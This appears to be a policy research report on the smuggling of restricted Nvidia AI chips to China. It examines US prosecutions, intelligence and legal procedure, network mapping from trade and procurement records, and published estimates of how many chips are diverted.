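In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two 28-year-old Chinese nationals. Prosecutors accused them of sending China tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including H100s, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). Their company, ALX Solutions of El Monte, allegedly arranged at least 21 shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* dates the alleged exports from October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025. The outcome of the case is unconfirmed.

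Earthmade Computer is another company in the Los Angeles area. A grand jury indicted its owner, Greg Lui, on 29 September 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. Prosecutors allege that Earthmade sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and gave American manufacturers false documents about the buyers. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024.

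One order shows how slowly such a case can develop. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that March that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. So a foreign official apparently had this information two and a half years before the indictment. When and how American investigators obtained the email is not public.

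Accounts of the Earthmade case conflict. Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) quotes John Eisenberg, a Justice Department official, on "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". But Eisenberg said almost exactly the same about Super Micro in March, and the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes him saying something different. Prokerala's quotation is probably about the Super Micro case, so it is poor evidence that Lui used dummy servers.

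An FBI official also went further than the charges, saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, whereas the reported details of the 27-server order mention only "a China-based buyer". There has been no conviction so far. Kovar (2026) sought comment from Lui and Earthmade for *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* but reached only a recorded message.

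| Case | Alleged value | Alleged period | Route to China | Alleged start to charge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Texas | At least $60 million bought by one company; about $30 million seized | November 2023 to mid-2025 | Singapore, Malaysia, Canada | 24 months (Yuan) | Hsu pleaded guilty; Yuan's outcome unconfirmed |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | October 2023 to 2025 | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | 29 months | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaiting trial; Chang and Shao at large |
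| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | Singapore, Malaysia | 34 months | Outcome unconfirmed |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | Malaysia, Singapore | At least 33 months | No conviction |

The delays are measured from the alleged start of each scheme, because prosecutors have not always given the date of the first shipment. They are also longer than the time investigators took to act. In the Texas case, agents seized the New Jersey equipment within three days of hearing about it, then spent six months preparing the charge against Yuan.

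*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026), a proposal for chips that report their own location, says that investigators reconstructed both California cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. Those records help prove what happened but arrive too late to stop it. The Texas agents had a source inside the warehouse business and another inside the suspect company. Inside sources like these are closer to what an intelligence agency tries to obtain abroad.

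### Why court cases give a partial picture

Prosecutions show only the networks that investigators caught and could charge. Suppose 20 networks buy chips from American suppliers and another 20 buy from distributors in Asia. If investigators catch and charge ten of the networks buying in America and one of those buying in Asia, a reader of the court record would wrongly conclude that most smuggling starts in the United States.

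The known cases are probably biased in this way. All four involved American sellers or companies, whose bank accounts, export filings and employees were within reach of American investigators. A broker in Singapore who buys from a local reseller and is paid by a Chinese firm may leave no record in the United States. It is also unclear why Malaysia and Singapore appear so often in the cases. They may be the main routes, or investigators may have learned to look there.

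Court papers cover failed schemes as well as successful ones, so adding up the values in them would mix purchases, attempts and completed diversions. In a Florida case from November 2025, two shipments got through and the authorities disrupted two more, according to Fortune (2025). That rate of one half cannot be applied to all shipments, because the authorities disrupt none from networks they never notice. In another case, three men allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, according to the Justice Department. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

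Intelligence could help correct the bias because agencies can look for networks that never touch an American company. Trade and ownership records can also reveal some of these networks. But intelligence is biased too, since agencies find most where they already have sources.

### Proving knowledge and intent

Showing that a chip reached China is often easier than showing that the seller knew it would. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren quoted this definition and argued that companies cannot escape liability by "self-blinding". A criminal conviction also requires wilfulness. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful,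 though not necessarily which rule it broke.

Private messages are often the best evidence of this. In the Thai case, one defendant allegedly warned another not to mention China explicitly in their texts because it could attract the government's attention. In Texas, a co-conspirator allegedly asked Yuan to make sure that the inspectors did not reveal where the goods were going or mention anyone in China, and Yuan replied, "Alright."

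Other messages in the Texas case are more ambiguous. When colleagues proposed paperwork that would make Yuan's company the customer, Yuan asked whether "manipulating this" would not be "quite obvious". Fox takes this to mean that Yuan recognised the inconsistencies in the documents. A defence lawyer could present it as an objection to falsifying them, and could point out that Yuan had earlier asked for a response "based on the facts". A conspiracy charge does not require the shipment to succeed, but because Yuan allegedly joined after agents had taken the equipment, this charge depends heavily on what Yuan knew about where it had been going.

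In the Earthmade case, the packing list for the 27 servers allegedly indicated that their chips needed a licence for China. That could help prosecutors show that Lui knew about the restriction. But someone else sent the email to the Malaysian official, so prosecutors would still have to connect Lui with the onward sale.

An intelligence agency might intercept a conversation in which a seller plainly discusses the Chinese buyer. The intercept would be valuable evidence, but it is the kind of material agencies are least willing to reveal in court.

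### From an intercepted message to a criminal case

Fox credits BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI with the Texas investigation and does not mention the CIA or the NSA. This omission is weak evidence that they were not involved, because Fox also states that the affidavit leaves out much of what investigators knew. The FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division took part in the Super Micro and Earthmade cases, but it has not said publicly whether secret reporting contributed.

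A hypothetical example, with details borrowed from a Texas case, shows how secret intelligence could support a prosecution. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message from a Hong Kong freight broker to a buyer in Shenzhen that reads, "Forty pallets leave New Jersey on Friday as adapters. The warehouse manager thinks they're for Canada."

The NSA can send investigators a sanitised version of the intelligence, for example that a Hong Kong broker is moving controlled servers out of New Jersey described as "adapters". Investigators would normally need the agency's permission to quote it in a warrant application or in court. The NSA leaves out the warehouse manager, because that detail seems unimportant and might help the broker identify which message the agency had read.

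**Finding independent evidence.** Agents then look for the same facts in sources they can discuss openly. They can search export filings for adapters leaving New Jersey, ask the freight company for its shipping documents and inspect the cargo before it leaves. The Texas agents used all three methods, whatever first led them to the network. If the boxes contain Nvidia servers, prosecutors can rely on the servers, the false filing and the agents' testimony, and the jury need not hear about the intercept. If agents find nothing, the lead cannot support a charge, but it may still help BIS decide which buyers to watch.

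**Asking for more intelligence.** The FBI may now want to know who else the broker supplies. Under 50 U.S.C. 3039, a 1996 law, intelligence agencies may collect information abroad about people who are not "US persons" when an American law enforcement agency asks them to. They may do so even if the requesting agency plans to use the results in a criminal investigation. Before the law, these agencies were often unsure whether they could collect for that purpose.

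The term "US persons" covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. The FBI could therefore ask the NSA to follow the Hong Kong broker, but could not use this law to have it follow an American warehouse manager. In the Super Micro case, a request could not have targeted Liaw, a US citizen, but could probably have targeted the Southeast Asian buyer. Only agencies that the Attorney General has designated may make such requests, so BIS would need that status or need to work through an agency that has it.

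The law also allows only four of the Defense Department's intelligence agencies to assist, including the NSA and the NGA, and bars members of the armed forces from taking part directly in arrests.

**Searching for evidence that helps the defence.** Suppose prosecutors charge the warehouse manager as well as the broker. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), they must disclose evidence favourable to the defendant that could affect the outcome. The second sentence of the intercepted message is important to the manager's defence because it suggests that the manager did not know about China, but the investigators never saw it. Unless prosecutors ask the NSA to search its files, they could charge someone whom the government's own intelligence tends to clear.

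The Supreme Court held in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) that prosecutors must learn of evidence favourable to the defence that is known to others acting on the government's behalf in the case. An agency that only passed on a tip may fall outside that group, but one that collected intelligence at the investigators' request, or whose analysts helped plan the investigation, is more likely to be included. This is a drawback of the joint teams that Chung and others propose. Staff detailed to work alongside BIS agents could supply better leads, but their home agencies might have to search more files, and some might hold back their most sensitive material to avoid this. A team could limit the problem by separating analysts who map networks from those who support a particular prosecution.

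**Protecting secrets in court.** Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 partly to prevent "graymail", in which defendants threaten to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. The act gives the judge a way to deal with secrets before trial. It does not make secret evidence admissible or remove prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence to the defense.

Prosecutors would show the intercept to the judge, usually without the defence present, and ask permission to give the manager's lawyers a substitute. The substitute might say that a participant in the shipment believed the manager thought the pallets were for Canada. If the defence wanted to use classified details at trial, it would have to give notice, and the judge would decide whether those details were relevant. The judge could accept a substitute only if it left the manager with substantially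 the same ability to mount a defence. If it did not, and the Attorney General still refused to release the original, the judge could dismiss the charge.

### The objection to hidden sources

Defence lawyers object that they cannot challenge surveillance they do not know about. An affidavit may begin with a search of export filings and never mention the intercept that prompted the search, a practice critics call "parallel construction". The defence then has no reason to ask whether the agency collected the communication lawfully, or what else the speakers said. In the closed hearings, a judge who has not heard the defence's full theory may also miss why a particular sentence in the evidence would help the defence.

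*United States v. Moalin* gives the objection some force. The FBI investigated Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, after a tip from the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. A jury convicted him in 2013 of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. His lawyers learned of the programme's role only after the trial, when officials publicly cited the case to defend the programme. In 2020, a federal appeals court found that the bulk collection was illegal.

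The government usually replies that a lead is not evidence. The defence can challenge every witness and document that the jury sees, whereas revealing the lead could expose an informant or prompt smugglers to change how they communicate. Judges can also review the secret material on the defendant's behalf. *Moalin* partly supports this reply, since the court upheld the convictions because it found that the illegal collection had not tainted the evidence at trial.

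But the court also said that prosecutors must notify defendants when they intend to use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance of those defendants. Its rulings bind federal courts in California, where the ALX Solutions and Earthmade cases are under way. The rule would probably not help the warehouse manager, who took no part in the intercepted conversation, but it could help an American seller who had written to the Hong Kong broker.

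The government's reply is convincing only if prosecutors know where a case began. If agents hide the lead from prosecutors too, nobody asks the agency to search for evidence that favours the defendant, and the judge has nothing to review. Agents can avoid this by keeping a classified record of each lead, what they did because of it and which evidence they found independently, and by giving prosecutors access to that record before they file charges.

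## Mapping smuggling networks from trade, procurement and ownership records

Networks that buy and resell chips entirely within Asia rarely appear in American court files, but they leave traces in customs data, Chinese government tenders and company registers. Researchers outside government have used these records to map parts of the trade. An intelligence agency can buy most of the same data, so its secret sources are most useful for the links that remain uncertain in public records.

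### How analysts build a network map

A network map lists people, companies and places, and the links between them, such as a shipment, a payment or a shared director. Analysts usually start with a record that names a restricted chip, then search other records for the same names and addresses.

In 2024, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for The New York Times and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. In trade records, it also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing such chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. Matching serial numbers would prove that the company sent the imported servers on to Beijing, but trade records seldom include serial numbers.

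For this reason, a careful analyst records the source of each link and how far to trust it. An invented example shows how the confidence can vary along one chain:

| Link | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A Vietnamese importer bought 20 H100 servers | Customs record naming the model | High |
| It sent the same servers to a Hong Kong company | Customs record that says only "servers", with a matching weight | Medium |
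| The Hong Kong company shares a director with a dealer in Xi'an | Two company registers with the same identity number | High |
| The dealer supplied those servers to a university | Contract award for 20 H100 servers, with no proof of delivery | Low |

The whole chain is less certain than any single link. If four independent links each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 41 percent.

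Names cause many of the errors in matching records. Different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet, and one company may use several English names. Registration numbers, including the 18-character code that China gives each company, are more reliable. A shared address may be weak evidence of a link if it belongs to an agent who registers hundreds of unrelated firms.

The last step is to look for the real buyer. Different parties may import the chips, pay for them and use them, so analysts need evidence about each.

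### What "Covert Compute" found

In "Covert Compute", published in September, C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutions directly bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that had no Nvidia credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

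A fact sheet on the same research, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives examples of varying strength. In one of the stronger examples, a state-owned telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s to a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with links to the state. C4ADS cites the contract as evidence of the purchase and corporate records as evidence of the supplier's ownership.

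Other entries are weaker evidence. Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded its tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards. The entry for Minzu University lists a facial recognition server without naming a chip. C4ADS marks which contracts the institutions had awarded, but if its total of 56 includes open tenders, the institutions may never have bought some of those chips.

The second pathway runs through trading companies. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, averaging $268,000 per shipment, which is close to the price of a single server in the Earthmade case. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, had earlier used export data to trace chips to China through Vietnam and Malaysia. The two findings support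 each other, though both depend on customs descriptions that traders write themselves.

The third pathway is hidden ownership. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that prosecutors have since linked to the Super Micro case. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it searched about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named, so a shipment declared as "adapters" would not appear. The first two pathways add up to only about $15 million, whereas Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for all smuggling through 2025. The C4ADS study is therefore more useful for finding companies and routes to investigate than for judging the size of the trade.

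### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed's ownership matters legally because the licence requirement for advanced chips extends to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a "web" of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who own or control a company, directly or through intermediaries) and said they "may have ties" to China.

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing business. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, 7Road split off its Singapore operation in 2023 and renamed it Megaspeed. Corporate filings listed Alice Huang as managing director for only the first eight months, although she has described herself as chief executive. A later director came from Singapore but worked in Shanghai. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes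 a sale to a shell company in 2023.

On paper, Megaspeed left its Chinese parent. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that it found no diversion, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) reports that William George, who investigates trade data, told CNN it was "incredibly hard" to look at the company and not see a Chinese state-sponsored network. George inferred this from the pattern of trade. The public records are consistent with a hidden Chinese owner, but also with a real sale to new owners who kept serving Chinese customers, so they support C4ADS's "may" better than George's stronger conclusion.

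Claims about ownership can also grow stronger as people repeat them. The New York Times reported that 7Road had ties to state-backed investors. Tom's Hardware later wrote that 7Road had set up the Singapore business "with financial backing from the PRC government". An analyst who relied on the later article would record a direct government link that the original report did not establish.

### The press investigations of November 2026

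Reporters used similar methods to find more recent purchases. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records for Reuters. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known company in the same province. The university does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

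The university also rented computing power. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each for access to servers with eight H200s at about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of buying one of the chips. Another institute paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, to run structural and fluid-dynamics simulations.

Baptista also found that Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September and that Beihang University, which works on military aviation, bought four A800s in April. The records contained little information about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were. Baptista had faced the same problem in March, when it emerged that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips. A week after the Reuters report on Northwestern Polytechnical, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities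 had bought restricted chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

These records identify the buyer and the last seller but don't show how the chips entered China. Investigators could work backwards by finding out who supplied the seller, but that information is probably in private invoices or messages.

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) started at the American end of the trade by examining RiCloud AI and Aivres, two Californian companies with Chinese owners. Faisal (2026) reports in *CBS Investigation* that RiCloud's parent is based in Shenzhen and that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. RiCloud later agreed to lease 300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

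Aivres used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Aivres itself is not listed. Between April 2024 and February 2026, it sent at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to customers in Southeast Asia, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

CBS could trace RiCloud partly because its parent is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and has to publish information about its business. A private owner would be harder to find. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new requirement to report their owners to the government, so American officials may not be able to identify those owners easily either.

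### Which purchases broke the rules

Finding a restricted chip in China does not prove that anyone smuggled it. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* noted in 2024 that buying and selling the chips is legal on the mainland, which is probably why universities name them openly in public notices. Some of the chips also entered China before the United States restricted them. Nvidia made this argument about tenders that Reuters found in 2024, and DatacenterDynamics reported that the documents did not show whether suppliers had used new servers or old stock.

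How convincing Nvidia's argument is depends on the chip:

| Chip | When exporters could lawfully sell it to China | What a purchase in late 2026 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | From 2020 until the United States restricted it in 2022 | Possibly old stock |
| A800 and H800 | From their release in 2022–23 until October 2023 | Possibly old stock |
| H100 | Hardly ever, because the restriction came before large-scale sales | Probably diversion |
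| H200 | Only with a licence, which BIS has considered case by case since January 2026 | Diversion, or a licensed import |

Sending controlled chips to a party on the Entity List requires a licence even if the seller is already in China. A dealer could therefore break US rules by selling Northwestern Polytechnical an A100 that had entered China lawfully. Investigators would learn little about current smuggling routes from that sale, but they could find one by tracing a new H100. The university's two H200s could have been smuggled in or resold by a licensed importer, and the suspects differ in each case.

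Tenders need similar care because they record what buyers asked for. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 military and government records to map 374 organisations and companies involved in procurement for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to The Wire China, PLA units and academies requested specific chip or computer models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Some of these requests may predate the controls. WireScreen, the data company that published the research, draws no conclusions about whether individual deliveries took place or how suppliers obtained the equipment.

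A supplier's partnership with Nvidia does not prove that a particular deal included Nvidia products either. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply organisations on the Entity List, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

Chinese companies have also used restricted chips lawfully by renting them abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to 2,300 Blackwell chips operated by an Indonesian company, an arrangement that lawyers considered legal in 2025. Those chips had come through Aivres. A rental that large would now exceed the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, but the rule does not make the earlier rental unlawful.

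The sales CBS examined took place inside the United States, so they were not exports. Whether RiCloud or Aivres needs a licence to send the chips abroad depends on the destination, the recipient's ownership and the intended user. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

### Following the money

Smugglers can give a false name for the buyer, but someone still has to pay for the chips, so analysts compare the party that pays with the party that receives the goods. According to *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*, ALX Solutions allegedly shipped its chips to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but a federal agent said the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

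A better-organised network can avoid this mismatch. For example, Malaysian companies allegedly paid Earthmade, and its servers also went to Malaysia first. Investigators would have to find out who had paid the Malaysian companies.

When a small company suddenly buys $100 million worth of servers, intelligence agencies need to know whether the money came from a customer's advance payment, a loan or an investment. If a Chinese technology company paid in advance, it is probably the real buyer. If a bank lent the money, its loan file may name the customer whose future payments would cover the debt. An investor might know nothing about where the chips were going.

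Megaspeed's funding is still disputed. Prosecutors allege that the businessman Shuwei Shao financed purchases in the scheme they have linked to the company. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* describes an allegation by the investment firm Culper Research that Alibaba was behind some of Megaspeed's financing. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price and would profit if investors believed the allegation, so an analyst should check it against the underlying company filings and, if possible, bank records.

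Bank records show the date and amount of each payment and the accounts at both ends. They can also reveal who has authority over an account, which company registers usually leave out. Many dollar payments between Asian companies pass through banks in New York, so American investigators may be able to trace a deal in which no American company took part. They probably would not see a payment in yuan between two accounts in China.

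A bank that notices something odd may file a confidential suspicious activity report with the US Treasury. One report might describe a new electronics company that receives large sums from China and sends nearly all the money to a server maker the same day. In November 2023, the Treasury and BIS asked banks to mark reports about export control evasion with a common search term, which makes them easier to find. The reports can link companies that have no directors or addresses in common, but each one records only a bank's suspicion. The bank usually sees an invoice rather than the cargo, and may not know whether "computer equipment" means H100s or office laptops.

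### What secret sources could add

No public account describes how US agencies have used secret sources to map a chip-smuggling network, so their likely contribution has to be inferred from what each source can observe.

Intercepted messages could show who gives a company its instructions. If a Megaspeed director regularly asked someone in China to approve purchases, that would be better evidence of control than a share register. But people in the trade may exaggerate their influence, and a single message can be ambiguous.

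An informant in a warehouse could photograph serial numbers before workers changed the labels. Investigators could then match the numbers to the manufacturer's sales records and find the original buyer. An accountant might explain which of several shell companies were really one business. Informants can lie, or know only a small part of the operation, so analysts would still look for a second source.

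Satellite images are most useful for large sites. According to Cryptopolitan, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports of about 136,000 chips did not appear to match what was running in its known data centres. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, those chips would need about 190 megawatts. Analysts could estimate from the cooling equipment and substations whether the sites could support that load. If the sites could not, the missing chips might be in China, in storage or at an unidentified site. Satellites could not show who was using the chips remotely, or help find a handful of chips such as the two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical.

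Agencies would get the most from these sources by using them to fill specific gaps in the evidence. In the hypothetical chain above, it is unclear whether the same servers left Vietnam and whether they reached the university. A photograph of the serial numbers at each end could settle both questions, while another report on the shared director would add little.

### Choosing where to break a network

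Removing the best-connected company in a smuggling network may disrupt it less than removing someone who is harder to replace. In a hypothetical network with nine routes into China, a freight forwarder serves six routes, but the smugglers can replace it in two weeks. A corrupt employee at a server distributor approves false orders for three routes, and the smugglers would need twenty weeks to recruit someone else with the same access.

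Removing the forwarder stops six routes for two weeks, a loss of 12 route-weeks. Removing the employee stops three routes for twenty weeks, a loss of 60 route-weeks. The employee is the better target because removing them causes five times as much disruption, even though the forwarder has twice as many connections.

The calculation assumes that every route carries the same number of chips and that smugglers cannot move orders from a closed route to an open one. If the other six routes had enough spare capacity, arresting the employee might not reduce the flow at all. The choice of target also depends on the chance of success. If investigators had only a one in five chance of removing the employee but were certain to stop the forwarder, the expected disruption would be 12 route-weeks for both targets.

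Removing both the forwarder and the employee would disrupt fewer route-weeks than the two figures added together if they served some of the same routes. If all three of the employee's routes also used the forwarder, six routes would stop for the first two weeks and three for the next eighteen, a total of 66 route-weeks rather than 72.

Investigators may learn more if they watch the forwarder for a while before acting against it. It handles cargo for six routes, so it could lead them to suppliers and buyers they have not yet identified. Some chips will get through in the meantime, and officials would have to decide how many they could accept.

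The time smugglers take to replace a company that stops shipping is the hardest number to estimate. Analysts could search trade records for earlier cases in which a similar company took over the customers, then measure the gap. Inside sources could explain how the smugglers found the replacement. Without such evidence, it might be better for an agency to compare a range of plausible times than to rely on one guess.

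Nvidia said that it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of chips afterwards, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed had reportedly made earlier purchases through Aivres rather than directly from Nvidia. If the later imports also came through resellers, or from orders placed before the cut-off, Nvidia's decision could not have stopped them on its own.

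### Mistaken matches and networks that re-form

A wrong link in a network map can do serious harm. If a company's director has the same name as a smuggler, a bank may close the company's account or a supplier may cancel its orders. A forwarder that carried one sealed consignment for a front company may be innocent. If the map is secret, neither company will know what to correct.

Analysts can also read too much into accurate facts about a company's executives. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies linked to China's military, partly because its founder had received a state award. A federal judge blocked the designation that March, finding the evidence too weak, and the Pentagon agreed to drop it. According to Faisal, the chief executive of RiCloud's parent company has a degree from a PLA college. That may justify further questions, but it does not show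 that the military controls the company or receives its chips.

Agencies could reduce these errors by requiring two independent sources before they pass on a company's name, and by giving each link an expiry date. Two news stories that rely on the same customs entry would count as one source. These rules would slow the work, so an agency might apply them strictly when recommending a penalty and more loosely when deciding which company to examine next.

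Maps of smuggling networks also go out of date quickly. WireScreen found that some suppliers to Tsinghua University were recently incorporated firms with little operating history, and that some companies bidding for military contracts had only one employee. A smuggler can easily abandon such a company. Brokers, funders and final customers are harder to replace, so analysts who track them are more likely to recognise the network under a new name.

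Publishing a map of one smuggling network can make the next network harder to map. Chinese data providers restricted foreign access to some corporate databases in 2023, after American researchers had used such records. If universities stopped naming chips in their tenders, outside researchers would lose much of their evidence. Agencies with their own sources in China would then have a larger advantage over those researchers, but fewer public records to check their sources against.

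## Estimating how many chips are diverted, and through which countries

A network map shows officials which companies to investigate, but not how much of the trade those companies handle. No US agency appears to have published an estimate of the total number of chips diverted to China. Official figures cover individual cases, such as the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His statement confirms that the trade exists but does not establish its size.

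Politicians have had to rely on the press for numbers. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) urged the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed and cited a newspaper's estimate that $1 billion of chips had reached China in three months. The intelligence agencies may have better figures. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that senior officials received an intelligence memo about Megaspeed in May 2026, but nobody has said publicly whether it included a count. The available estimates of total chip diversion therefore come from outside researchers.

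### The CNAS model

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates a total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is, if the input ranges are sensible.

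The model covers two smuggling methods. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and pass them to vendors in China. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 vendors openly advertising controlled chips in July 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150, roughly half to double the Journal's count of 70. They also assumed that each vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average.

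In the other method, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk, divert some and keep the rest as cover. Grunewald and Fist assumed that between one and ten companies did this, that each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, and that each diverted 40 to 99 percent of them. A company that diverted too many might reveal the diversion by using little power, having few customers or never asking for maintenance.

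The estimate assigns a 75 percent chance that smugglers use only shell companies on a large scale and a 20 percent chance that they use both methods. The remaining 5 percent, modelled as random noise, allows for the whole framework being wrong.

The estimate depends most on sales per vendor. At the geometric midpoints of the two shell-company ranges, 75 vendors would each sell about 130 chips a month, or roughly 118,000 a year together. Changing only the number of vendors gives a yearly total of 59,000 to 235,000, while changing only the sales per vendor gives 15,000 to 906,000.

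The bottom of the sales range is 17 chips a month, or about 200 a year, which Grunewald and Fist give as the average per vendor in news reports. If 70 vendors had each sold 200, the total would have been only 14,000. Grunewald and Fist set most of the range higher because reporters had also documented single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Some vendors clearly sell on that scale, but nobody knows how many, so the median depends heavily on judgement.

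Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 57 listings for servers, averaging about 1,200 chips in stock, and 75 listings for individual cards, averaging 400. Multiplying the listings by their average stock gives about 98,000 chips. But only some sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and several vendors may have been advertising the same wholesaler's chips. The figure also describes stock at one moment rather than a year's sales.

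Interviews with smugglers give a lower estimate that needs less extrapolation. Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that journalists at The Information had spoken to participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At about $50,000 per chip, the price in the Malaysian shell-company case, the eight networks would have handled at least 16,000 chips. The CNAS median is almost nine times as high because it includes additional smuggling that CNAS modeled from limited evidence.

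### Epoch AI's estimate and others

In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based one calculation on chips that left lawful supply chains (median 530,000) and another on chips on sale in China (median 700,000). The two results should roughly agree, because smugglers must both divert a chip and deliver it to a buyer.

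To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch compiled allegations from indictments and news reports covering about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch used a median of about 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The top of its range is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

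The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. By a rough calculation, a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents and a detection rate of 25 percent imply that about 130,000 were both detected and delivered. If investigators and journalists had detected only 10 percent of the trade, the total would be 1.3 million. If they had detected 80 percent, it would be about 160,000.

Two entries, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch's list of cases. In April, Epoch thought that Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro indictment were different companies. Prosecutors have since linked the Super Micro shipments to Megaspeed, so some servers may be counted in both entries. If the entries overlap completely, the list's total would fall from 282,000 H100 equivalents to about 171,000, but the resale calculation would not change.

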